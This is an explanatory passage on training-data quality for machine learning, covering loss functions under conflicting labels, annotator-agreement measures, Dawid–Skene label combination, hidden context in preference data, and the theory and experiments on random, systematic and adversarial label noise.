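A learner's training objective, the measure of error that training reduces, determines what it does with conflicting examples. Suppose the corpus contains ten nearly identical tickets. In six, the clerk promised a reply within 2 hours, and in the other four, within 24 hours.

If the learner minimizes the number of errors, it will choose the majority's answer of 2 hours, which is wrong four times, over 24 hours, which is wrong six times.

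If the learner minimises squared error, it looks for the number c that makes 6(c − 2)² + 4(c − 24)² as small as possible. The minimum is at the average:

c = (6 × 2 + 4 × 24) / 10 = 10.8 hours

The average of 10.8 hours is a reply time that no clerk ever promised, and it may suit neither the urgent customers nor the office's schedule. An average is more likely to be a sensible compromise when it combines two estimates of the same quantity.

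With logarithmic loss, the learner gives each answer a probability. If q is the probability of "2 hours", the average loss is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when q = 0.6, so the learner reproduces the clerks' answers in their original proportions. If the software then always picks the most probable answer, it returns to the majority rule, but if it draws answers at random according to their probabilities, similar customers will get different promises.

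A model trained with logarithmic loss on each wind speed separately would give "5" a probability of 73% and "06" a probability of 80%. If the software drew each number independently, about 64% of forecasts that mention both speeds would mix the styles. A language model can avoid this mixing by taking account of the text it has already written. In the corpus, the style of one number almost completely determines the style of the next, so a model that has just written "05" can learn to continue with "06", which would keep the style consistent within each forecast, though it would still vary between forecasts.

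### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

To find inconsistency, the builder needs more than one label for the same input. Identical inputs are rare in most corpora, so the usual method is to have two or more people independently label the same sample of inputs. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of inputs to which they gave the same label.

Raw agreement can be high just because one label is very common. Suppose two clerks sort the same 100 tickets into "Security" and "other":

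| | Second clerk: Security | Second clerk: other |
|---|---|---|
| First clerk: Security | 5 | 5 |
| First clerk: other | 5 | 85 |

They agreed on 90 of the 100 tickets, but on only five of the 15 for which at least one of them chose Security.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

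Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, pₑ, is what the clerks would reach if each kept using the labels in the same proportions but assigned them at random. Both clerks chose "other" 90% of the time and Security 10% of the time, so

pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both clerks had used each label half the time, pₑ would have been 0.5, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

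*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) analyzed how researchers use people to evaluate long generated texts. Its annotators answered questions about published papers, and the lead authors compared those answers with an agreed set. Agreement was 81% on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51, and 69% on questions with several possible answers, with a kappa of 0.52. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is lower when there are more answers to choose from, so the two results were about equally good.

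For more than two annotators, or when some labels are missing, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others, so that on a four-point scale a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts more than one between 1 and 2.

A common convention treats an alpha of at least 0.8 as reliable and values from 0.667 to 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* points out that such thresholds are arbitrary and have no theoretical basis. Few of the alphas it collected from published datasets were above 0.8, and most were below 0.667.

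These coefficients are hard to interpret when one answer is very rare. For *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) had a team read 200 research papers and record how each obtained its training data. On one question with very uneven answers, 84% of the individual labels matched the team's final decision, yet alpha was only 0.10. The team strongly advises against relying on alpha for data like theirs. But a low value can also indicate a real problem, as it did for the two clerks, whose agreement came almost entirely from easy tickets. It is safest to report raw agreement, a corrected measure and the counts for each label.

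The sample also has to be large enough to estimate kappa precisely. With 100 tickets, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the clerks' kappa of 0.44 runs from 0.12 to 0.77. To narrow this to 0.1 either way, the company would need about 1,070 tickets with two labels each. Even a kappa of 1 doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct, because people can share a wrong practice.

### How often dataset papers report agreement

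Users of an existing corpus often can't find out how consistent it is. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets and found that 52% of those with human annotators reported a measure of agreement. Many gave the number without interpreting it, and some described values below 0.3 as "reasonable". In 46% of the datasets where several labels might have needed combining, the paper didn't make clear how they were combined.

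Reporting is no better in applied research. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* examined 74 papers in which people labelled tweets to train a classifier. About 24% didn't report who the labellers were, and 46% didn't report whether more than one person had labelled the same tweet. Of the 37 papers that reported overlapping labels, 26 gave a measure of agreement. In the 2021 follow-up across many scientific fields, Geiger and colleagues found 45 papers that apparently used human labels created for the study, and only six of these reported that several people had labelled the same items.

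The largest of these surveys suggests some improvement. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The share of tasks with no measure of agreement fell from 66% in 2018–2021 to 58% in 2022–2025, although these figures include tasks where such a measure doesn't apply, such as free writing. The share with published guidelines doubled, from 20% to 40%. Over the whole period, papers mentioned training the annotators for only 19% of tasks.

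On 41 papers that people had also coded, the language model matched the final human labels 79.9% of the time. Two human coders matched each other about as often (79.2%, with an alpha of 0.585). Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute much of the human disagreement to vague descriptions in the papers. They also caution that researchers may have trained annotators or measured agreement without mentioning it. A buyer of data can at least ask for the individual labels and easily calculate agreement from them.

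### Four causes of disagreement

A low kappa doesn't show why people disagreed. The builder can take a sample of disputed examples back to the annotators and ask each of them to explain the label. The answers usually point to one of four causes, which need different repairs:

| Cause | Example in the support office | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A clerk overlooks the last line of a long ticket | The clerk changes the label after a second look | Second look, or adjudication |
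| Unclear instructions | The guidelines don't mention disputed charges on old accounts | Clerks read the same rule differently | Rewrite the rule and relabel the affected tickets |
| Missing input | Clerks see the customer's account history, but the corpus has only the message | Clerks agree when they see the same history | Add the history to the input |
| Judgement or taste | Clerks differ on whether a reply sounds friendly | Clerks keep their answers after discussion | Keep the spread of answers, or choose one policy |

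Slips can account for most disagreement when the items are long. Geiger and colleagues' team looked for up to 15 pieces of information in each research paper. When members disagreed, it was usually because some had missed a passage that others had found, and those members then changed their answers. They less often interpreted the same passage differently, especially after the first few weeks. Adjudication, which means settling a disagreement on one final label, is straightforward for slips because everyone accepts the result.

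Asking the same person to label an item twice helps to distinguish mistakes from preferences, because someone with a settled preference should give the same answer again. But the 2019 Twitter study cites an analysis of 17 crowdsourced datasets on the sentiment of texts, in which people's agreement with their own earlier labels never exceeded an alpha of 0.8 and was sometimes below 0.5. Such figures set a rough limit on how much agreement to expect between different people. Experts' answers can also change over time. When Reiter and colleagues asked one of the STOP experts to write letters for the same two smokers 15 months later, he wrote somewhat different letters, and smokers preferred the new ones.

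Barrett and Sherman (2019), in *Improving ML Training Data with Gold-Standard Quality Metrics*, describe a project that repeatedly rewrote unclear labelling instructions. Two experienced attorneys rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how closely one legal sentence paraphrased another. After they labelled a batch, the researchers calculated agreement, asked them about the disputed pairs, and rewrote the instructions for the next round. Agreement, measured by alpha, reached 0.889 in the fifth round.

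Five less experienced legal workers then took over. After practising on ten sets of 50 pairs, they labelled 35,136 pairs over three months. Labelling every pair several times would have been too expensive, so each had only one label. Twice a week, however, several workers labelled the same small set of 60 to 150 pairs, and the attorneys used the disagreements to advise them. Alpha was mostly above 0.8 from the start, but it kept getting steadier until near the end of the three months. Barrett and Sherman conclude that a short training period may not be enough for a difficult task. They had no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the attorneys' advice and how much from practice.

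Agreement can also rise for reasons other than better instructions. In the Twitter study, complete agreement among the labellers rose from 67% in the first round to 85% in the second, after the team revised its scheme. But agreement was also easier to reach in the second round. As few as two people re-examined each paper, with a summary of the earlier answers in front of them, whereas in the first round all five people had to give the same label.

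### Adding the missing input

If labels are inconsistent because they depend on information the learner doesn't have, better instructions won't help. Suppose the clerks send a ticket that says "it happened again" to Billing when the customer's last complaint was about a charge, and to Technical when it was about a crash. Every label is right, but a learner given only the message gets two different labels for the same input. Adding the customer's previous ticket to the input removes the contradiction.

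Reiter and colleagues suggest treating the author as an input in the same way. The training data would then pair "F3, 6 knots" with "06" and "F5, 6 knots" with "6". When the software is in use, the builder can set the author to F5, for example, to get forecasts without leading zeros. Unlike training on F5's texts alone, this lets the learner use the other forecasters' examples for everything that doesn't depend on personal style, including kinds of weather that F5 seldom described.

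An author label reflects all of a person's habits, good and bad, so if F5 also leaves out time phrases when in a hurry, the software may copy that too. Using a separate setting for each stylistic choice avoids this, but someone has to identify the choices first. An added input is useful only if it will be available when the system runs. If the support software can't read account histories, the company will have to let it ask the customer a question or pass the ticket to a clerk.

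### Combining labels with the Dawid–Skene method

When several people have labelled the same example and one answer is right, the simplest way to resolve their disagreements is a majority vote. If three clerks are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, 34% of the datasets whose labels could have needed combining used a majority vote, and 14% had skilled people decide each case.

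A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, although some are more careful than others. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates the annotators' reliability and the true labels together. It doesn't need a set of known answers. Here are ten invented tickets that three clerks have labelled:

| Tickets | Ana | Ben | Cara | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Security | Security | Security | Security |
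| 3 and 4 | Security | Security | Other | Security |
| 5 and 6 | Security | Other | Security | Security |
| 7 | Security | Other | Other | Other |
| 8, 9 and 10 | Other | Other | Other | Other |

1. Start with a provisional answer for each ticket. Here the majority vote makes tickets 1 to 6 Security and tickets 7 to 10 Other.

2. Use these answers to estimate how common each label is and how each clerk uses it. Security makes up 6/10 of the tickets. Ana labelled all six Security tickets correctly, while Ben and Cara each found four of the six. Of the four Other tickets, Ana labelled one as Security, and Ben and Cara labelled none that way.

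3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true label. For ticket 7, multiply the share of each label by the chance that the clerks would have answered as they did:

   If Security: 0.6 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.067

   If Other: 0.4 × 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 0.100

   The probability that ticket 7 belongs to Security is therefore 0.067 / (0.067 + 0.100) = 40%. The other nine tickets keep their labels.

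4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities. Ticket 7 now counts as 0.4 of a Security ticket and 0.6 of an Other ticket. Ana's rate of false alarms falls to 0.6/3.6, or 1/6, and Ben and Cara's rate of missed Security tickets rises to 2.4/6.4, or 0.375. The two products become 0.64 × 0.375² = 0.09 and 0.36 × 1/6 = 0.06, so the probability rises to 60%.

Further rounds give 72% and 80%, and the figure gradually approaches 100%, so the method overrules the majority. Ben and Cara often miss Security tickets that the others find, so the fact that they didn't label ticket 7 as Security is only weak evidence against that label. Nothing else in the table suggests that Ana labels tickets as Security when they aren't.

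In general, if πₖ is the share of label k and θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that annotator j writes l when the true label is k, step 3 calculates

P(true label is k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(k, l₁) × θ₂(k, l₂) × …

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

Ten tickets are far too few to justify near certainty about ticket 7. Practical versions can reduce this problem by adding small starting counts, so that no estimated rate is exactly 0 or 1. The method assumes that annotators make their errors independently once the true label is known. If Ben and Cara learned the same bad habit from the same supervisor, the method will still count their matching labels as independent evidence. It also assumes that each ticket has one true label. If Ana has a broader idea of what Security should handle, the calculation can't determine whether the company shares it.

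Only two papers in the survey reported using Dawid–Skene. The survey cites evidence that such methods can produce better labels than voting, but it describes the majority vote as a strong baseline. One paper that used both reported better results with the vote. The extra calculation is most likely to help when annotators differ widely in skill and each has labelled many examples.

### When one model supplies all the labels

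A builder can also get consistent labels by having a language model write them. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) tested this on the task of identifying patterns of biased thinking in messages to therapists, such as assuming other people have a low opinion of you. In the original dataset, two human annotators agreed on only 33.7% of the messages they both labelled. Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-4 five times on each message and kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs. Agreement between runs, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was as high as 0.78.

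Models trained on GPT-4's labels scored higher than models trained on the human labels. But each model was tested on labels from the same source as its training data, so the higher scores show mainly that GPT-4's labels were easier to predict. When experts compared the two sets of labels, they expressed no clear preference and often disagreed with each other.

Running one model five times does not produce five independent judgments. In one example, a mother wrote that her five-year-old daughter was hearing voices. Under one set of instructions and settings, GPT-4 labeled the message "personalization", or taking undue blame for events, in all five runs, while GPT-4o found no distortion in any of its five. Since these answers conflict, at least one model was consistently wrong.

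### Disagreement in preference data

Annotators who produce preference data often work without exact instructions about what makes one answer better than another, and disagreement is common. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, its annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If they favoured neither position, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 73% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46.

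Some of this disagreement is systematic because people judge by different criteria. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how standard preference training handles "hidden context", which is anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, the criterion they had in mind, or even the day of the week.

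That training usually gives each answer a score, u, and assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The learner adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with hidden context, the scores rank the answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer wins against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for every rival a voter ranks below them.

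Suppose the support company is choosing between a brief, a full and a rambling reply to a customer. Sixty percent of the annotators value brevity and rank the replies brief, full, rambling. The other 40% value completeness and rank them full, rambling, brief. Nobody records which criterion each annotator used.

| Reply | Wins against brief | Wins against full | Wins against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
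| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The brief reply beats each of the others in a direct vote, but the full reply gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the rambling one. If the company removes the rambling reply, the brief reply wins 60% to 40%. Including a reply that nobody would want to send therefore changes which good reply the model scores highest.

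During fitting, the learner raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the score predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing without limit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their actual win rates. The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the learner can give each answer any score, but with real preference data, neither condition holds exactly.

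A Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college, trained on feedback from mostly high-income users. These users find information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, slightly annoying, but it can be very important to low-income users. With invented numbers, if 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, the average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 points. Yet the model learns to omit the information, because 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out.

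If people rated each answer numerically by its value to them, minimizing squared error would recover the average of +1.2. Averaging produced a useless promise of 10.8 hours in the earlier example, but it is an advantage here. Comparisons can produce the same ranking as the average if individual differences are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that without these conditions, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are, because a comparison records which answer won but not by how much. With ratings, however, a few people with extreme opinions can dominate the result.

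Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. Someone who wants the brief reply to win could lower the full reply's average by ranking it last, below the rambling one. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count has this problem.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a real dataset that mixed two criteria. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The researchers trained scoring models on each half separately and on both together. They then had the models score pairs of answers to "jailbreak" requests, which are written to trick an assistant into harmful behaviour, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher.

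| Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched human choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model often let a helpful but harmful answer win. To detect such conflicts, the researchers replaced the single score with a range of scores. In one version, each answer has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a beats b is

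Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. A large spread means that people judge the answer very differently. Variation between answers explained 89% of the total variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The mixture was therefore detectable without labels for which criterion applied to which comparison.

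A cautious system can then judge an answer by the low end of its range instead of the middle. In another version of the method, this reduced the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing how often the model matched human choices on helpfulness.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise think labelling should find the answer on which careful people would agree. The legal project supports this view, because most of the early disagreement disappeared once the instructions were clear. In Geiger and colleagues' experience, too, people usually gave way when someone showed them the passage they had missed. A single answer is also needed in practice, because a ticket has to go to one team and a forecast has to use one style. Keeping every clerk's habits in the training data would make the service less predictable without helping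 anyone.

Others argue that much disagreement is real and that a single label hides it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite studies in which annotators' demographic backgrounds affected what they found offensive, and their political attitudes affected what they labelled as sexist. They also describe a 2023 project in which 14 people labelled 15,000 online comments, with three people deciding whether each comment contained an attack. Although the annotators had passed a screening test, received training and worked from extensive guidelines, all three agreed on only 49.4% of comments, and kappa was 0.31. A majority vote would give every comment a single label, including the half on which one person in three disagreed. If the same minority is outvoted each time, a model trained on those labels will consistently fail to reflect that group's judgement.

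People who want to correct inconsistent labels and people who want to preserve the disagreement often have different tasks in mind, and the choice depends on why the labelers disagree. If they would agree after seeing the same information and a clear rule, the company should correct the labels. If they would still differ, it can use the distribution of their answers as the training target. For example, when three of five people find a reply rude, the label becomes "60% rude" instead of "rude", and training with logarithmic loss teaches the model to predict that proportion. The software can then send divisive replies to a person or apply a stricter standard to them.

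Keeping the spread of opinion on each example costs more than settling on one label, because a few labels give a poor estimate of that spread. If people are divided 60 to 40, three annotators will still be unanimous 28% of the time. A company with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting several opinions on each ticket and labeling more tickets once each. In favor of single labels, scattered mistakes may do little harm in a large corpus. Whichever it chooses, the company should store every individual label with the annotator's name or code. It can compute majority votes, Dawid–Skene estimates or proportions from those records at any time, but it can't recover the individual labels from a file of final answers.

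## Deciding how much error the training can tolerate

Suppose the support company checks a sample of its 10,000 tickets and estimates that 4% of the labels are wrong. It can correct the labels, collect more tickets, change how it trains the model, or accept the error. The right choice depends more on whether the errors are random or systematic than on the 4% rate.

### Why evenly random errors keep the best rule in front

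Take a task with two labels, "Security" and "other", and suppose that clerks accidentally flip each label with probability η, whatever the ticket says. Let e be the true error of a rule, meaning the share of tickets for which it gives the wrong output. The rule disagrees with the recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the label is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

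measured disagreement = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e

As long as η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so a rule with a lower true error also has a lower expected disagreement. With η = 0.2, rules with true errors of 5% and 10% disagree with 23% and 26% of the labels, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3. With η = 0.4, they disagree with 41% and 42%. At η = 0.5, every rule disagrees with half the labels, and the corpus contains no information about which rule is best.

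Random errors therefore make good and bad rules harder to tell apart, and more examples can compensate. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird worked out how many in 1988. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives their bound in this form:

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of rules the learner can choose from, ε is the limit the true error must stay below, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The bound assumes that one of the rules is perfect and that the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. If the builder knows only an upper limit on η, they use that limit in the formula instead.

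The proof uses the fact that a bad rule, one with a true error of ε or more, has an expected disagreement at least ε(1 − 2η) higher than the perfect rule's. If the sample is large enough to measure every rule's disagreement to within half of that difference, no bad rule can have a lower measured disagreement than the perfect rule. Halving a sampling error takes four times as many examples, which is why the factor 1 − 2η is squared. The table gives the results for a million rules, with ε and δ both at 5%.

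| Error rate, η | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 21,900 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 38,900 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 350,000 |

The totals are conservative, and Laird later proved a tighter bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The bound also doesn't account for computing time. Angluin and Laird proved that even for some very simple families of rules, finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the examples is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

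The factor is still useful for comparing how long extra labelling and rechecking would take. At an error rate of 4%, it is 1/0.92², or 1.18, so the company could make up for random slips with about 1,800 extra tickets. Labelling them at 30 seconds each takes 15 hours, whereas rechecking the existing 10,000 takes 83. The two take the same time when the factor is 2, at an error rate of about 15%. Above that rate, rechecking is faster, if it finds the errors.

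We can estimate η with the same algebra. A perfect rule has a true error of zero, so its measured disagreement is η, and the lowest disagreement that any rule reaches is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird used this to find a safe upper limit by trying 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, with a larger sample each time, until the guess was comfortably above the lowest disagreement. But the method works only if the errors are random. If a model has learned the clerks' habitual mistakes, it will agree with their wrong labels and the estimate will be too low.

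### More labels and uneven error rates

With K labels and errors spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong ones, the right label remains the most common as long as 1 − η > η/(K − 1), which simplifies to

η < (K − 1)/K

The limit on the share of wrong labels is two-thirds for three teams and 90% for ten labels. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that at any error rate below this limit, certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows.

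A similar limit may explain a result that surprised Karr and Ruane (2026) in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*. They trained four kinds of classifier to tell which of three viruses a short piece of DNA came from, and damaged the training inputs by changing each base (one of the four chemical letters) with a fixed probability. Accuracy fell steadily until that probability reached about 0.75, then collapsed. With four bases, (K − 1)/K is also 0.75. If the three possible replacements are equally likely, a base changed with that probability carries no information about the original. After the collapse, all four classifiers assigned almost everything to the same virus, so they agreed closely and were mostly wrong. Agreement among models trained on the same bad data is weak evidence that they are right.

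Real clerks also make more mistakes on difficult tickets than on easy ones. Massart noise describes labels whose error rate varies from input to input but always stays below one half. Under this kind of noise, a perfect rule still has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels, but an imperfect rule can have lower disagreement than a more accurate one. Suppose clerks never mislabel clear tickets and mislabel 40% of ambiguous ones. Rule A is wrong on 4% of all tickets, all of them clear, so its disagreement is 4 points above that of a perfect rule. Rule B is wrong on 6%, all of them ambiguous. Each mistake on an ambiguous ticket adds only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 times as much disagreement as one on a clear ticket, so rule B is only 1.2 points above the perfect rule. Rule B therefore looks better than rule A, although it makes 50% more mistakes.

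### Errors that more data does not remove

The algebra changes if the errors are systematic. If clerks send every report of a stolen account with a disputed charge to Billing, a rule that copies this habit matches every label, while the desired rule disagrees with a share η of them. The copying rule therefore fits the labels better however small η is, and extra examples only make training more likely to select it.

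Deliberate tampering can be worse still. Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied an attacker who gets to replace each example with probability η, and can put in any input with any label. They proved that no learner can guarantee a true error below ε if

η ≥ ε/(1 + ε)

The limit is about 4.8% for a target of 5% and about 0.99% for a target of 1%. For random flips of two-way labels, it is almost 50%.

Diochnos proves this with two inputs, which make up shares 1 − ε and ε of real cases. Two candidate rules agree on the first input and disagree on the second. The attacker controls a share η of the examples and uses all of them to show the second input with the wrong label. That input then appears with the right label at a rate of (1 − η)ε and with the wrong label at a rate of η. If η = ε/(1 + ε), the two rates are equal, so the corpus looks the same whichever rule is correct. The learner can only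 guess, and if it guesses wrong, its error is ε.

The attack depends on being able to insert inputs. An attacker who can change only labels, and only on examples picked at random, does no more damage in this theory than random flips, because the worst he can do is flip every label he reaches. But an attacker who chooses his targets needs to change very few labels. If 50 of the 10,000 tickets report stolen accounts, relabelling those 50 is enough to teach the model the wrong output for all such tickets, even though the overall error rate is only 0.5%. This is another reason to measure the error rate separately for each important kind of ticket.

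### An experiment on support tickets

In November 2026, Khan and Misri measured the effect of wrong labels on tasks much like the support company's, in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. Their model, Laya, has about 395 million parameters. It reads a message and a question with named options, and gives each option a probability. Its tasks included choosing one of twelve support topics, the right department, the type of hardware failure and the level of urgency.

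A language model wrote every message to fit an intended answer. Khan and Misri then gave the same model only the message and the options, and kept the message if the model chose the intended answer. This produced 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test items. Laya scored 69.4% before fine-tuning and 86.9% after fine-tuning on all the training examples.

They then deliberately changed some of the training labels, but not the test labels, and retrained the model. Random errors replaced a label with any other option. Confusable errors always replaced a given label with the same wrong option, the one that models trained on clean labels gave the highest probability. For example, login questions were relabeled as password questions.

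| Training labels | Rows changed | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 86.9% | – |
| 10% random errors | 263 | 86.7% | 0.2 |
| 20% random errors | 548 | 83.5% | 3.4 |
| 40% random errors | 1,103 | 78.1% | 8.7 |
| 20% confusable errors | 548 | 79.4% | 7.4 |

The loss of 0.2 points with 10% random errors is too small to distinguish from chance, though the 95% confidence interval includes losses of up to 1.7 points. The model trained with these errors and a model trained on clean rows gave different answers to 8.1% of the test items. Two models trained on the same clean rows with different random settings differed on 9.5% on average.

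At the same rate of 20%, confusable errors did more than twice as much damage as random ones. Unlike random errors, they all fall on one wrong option, and that option is plausible. No run tested these two differences separately. A simple classifier based on word and letter sequences did worse with the same labels, losing 19.5 points with 40% random errors and 35.1 points with 40% confusable errors. In the second case, about 60% of the labels for each answer were right and 40% gave the same wrong answer, which is close to a tie.

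Random errors in the training data also made Laya underconfident. After clean training, the average probability it gave to its chosen answer was 6.6 points above its accuracy. The average was 12.3 points below its accuracy after training with 20% random errors, and 24.3 points below with 40%. A company that passes uncertain tickets to clerks would send them far too many unless it lowered its confidence threshold. Some of the underconfidence may come from adjusting Laya's probabilities on a sample of the corrupted rows.

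### Noisy rows or fewer clean ones

Khan and Misri also estimated how many clean rows would have given the same accuracy as each corrupted set.

| Rows used | Errors | Accuracy | Equivalent clean rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,413 | 20% random | 79.7% | 481 (34%) |
| 2,818 | 20% random | 83.5% | 1,098 (39%) |
| 2,818 | 20% confusable | 79.4% | 455 (16%) |

With half the rows, 20% random errors lowered accuracy by 5.6 points instead of 3.4, so a company with little data has more to gain from correcting the errors. To reach 82% accuracy, Laya needed about 859 clean rows or about 2,149 rows with 20% random errors, which is 2.5 times as many. The Angluin-Laird factor for this error rate is close, at 2.8, but that may be luck, since the bound is for two-way labels and a learner that starts from nothing. As a rough guide, careful labelling is worth paying for if it costs less than about 2.5 times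 as much per ticket as labelling with 20% random errors.

Deleting the wrong rows would probably have worked as well as correcting them. Deleting all 548 would have left 2,270 correct rows, and a clean run with only 2,108 rows reached 87.0%. Deletion works only if the errors are scattered. If clerks mislabel every ticket of one kind, deleting the errors leaves no examples of that kind.

The original labels weren't perfect either. A language model from a different family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. On questions with a choice of named options, 16 of its 33 disagreements named the confusable answer, which suggests that natural errors fall somewhere between the two artificial kinds, random and confusable. Khan and Misri estimate by interpolation that a 3.5% error rate lowers accuracy by 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 points if they are confusable. The support company's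 4% error rate might reduce overall accuracy by a similar amount, though the loss could be much larger for particular kinds of ticket.

The evidence for these figures is thin. Khan and Misri trained only one model for each combination of errors and corpus size, and even two clean models trained on 564 rows differed by more than 2 points. They used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may have made those errors look somewhat more harmful than they are. The training and test messages came from the same language model, so real customers' tickets would probably be harder. No person labelled the messages, and people make kinds of mistakes that the experiment didn't imitate.

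### How neural networks can withstand errors and also memorise them

Older work on images suggests a far higher tolerance. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled handwritten digit, and a neural network still recognised more than 90% of new digits. It did so even though about 10.9% of the labels for each digit were right, only slightly more than the share of about 9.9% for each wrong label. Another network reached 85% accuracy on the photographs in CIFAR-10 with ten random labels for each correct one.

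But Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without removing correct ones. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, they needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one (22,000 examples in total), and about 10,000 when there were 50 (510,000 in total). They also note that clean labels always did better for the same number of examples. Their result is consistent with Angluin and Laird's conclusion that a very large corpus can make up for a very high rate of random error.

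They also tested errors that favoured particular wrong labels, and found little extra harm until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. Laya, however, lost much more accuracy when errors favoured one option. The amount of data may explain the difference. With plenty of data, a learner can detect even a narrow lead for the right label, but with 2,818 rows divided among many questions and options, it needs a wider lead.

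Using larger batches of examples is an easy change that can help a neural network tolerate errors. The network bases each adjustment on the average of a batch. Random errors within the batch push it in different directions and partly cancel out, while correct examples push it the same way. Rolnick and colleagues found that when there were many errors, larger batches improved accuracy and the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was lower.

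Neural networks can also learn the errors in their training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. Several networks learned all of these labels but did no better than chance on new photographs. On ImageNet, one network reproduced 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still learned every label, and their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels.

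A low training error is therefore not evidence that the labels are right, or that the network has ignored the wrong ones. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) adds that networks that memorised the same random labels can classify new images very differently.

### Why stopping early helps

Whether a network ignores wrong labels or memorises them depends partly on how long it trains. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses this mathematically for a small two-layer network. In its setup, each input has a signal, which is the same for every example of its true class, and a random part unique to that example. Some labels are flipped at random.

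In the first stage, every correctly labelled example pushes the network towards the signal, while the unique parts have little in common, so the network learns the signal. By the end of this stage, it assigns every example its true class, including the mislabelled ones.

In the second stage, the network already fits the correct examples well, and they have less and less influence. Most of the remaining training error comes from the mislabelled examples, which the network can fit only by memorising their unique parts. It then makes mistakes on new inputs that contain similar patterns. The theorem uses a test that mixes patterns from the training examples into the new inputs, and the final error on this test is at least half the rate at which labels were flipped.

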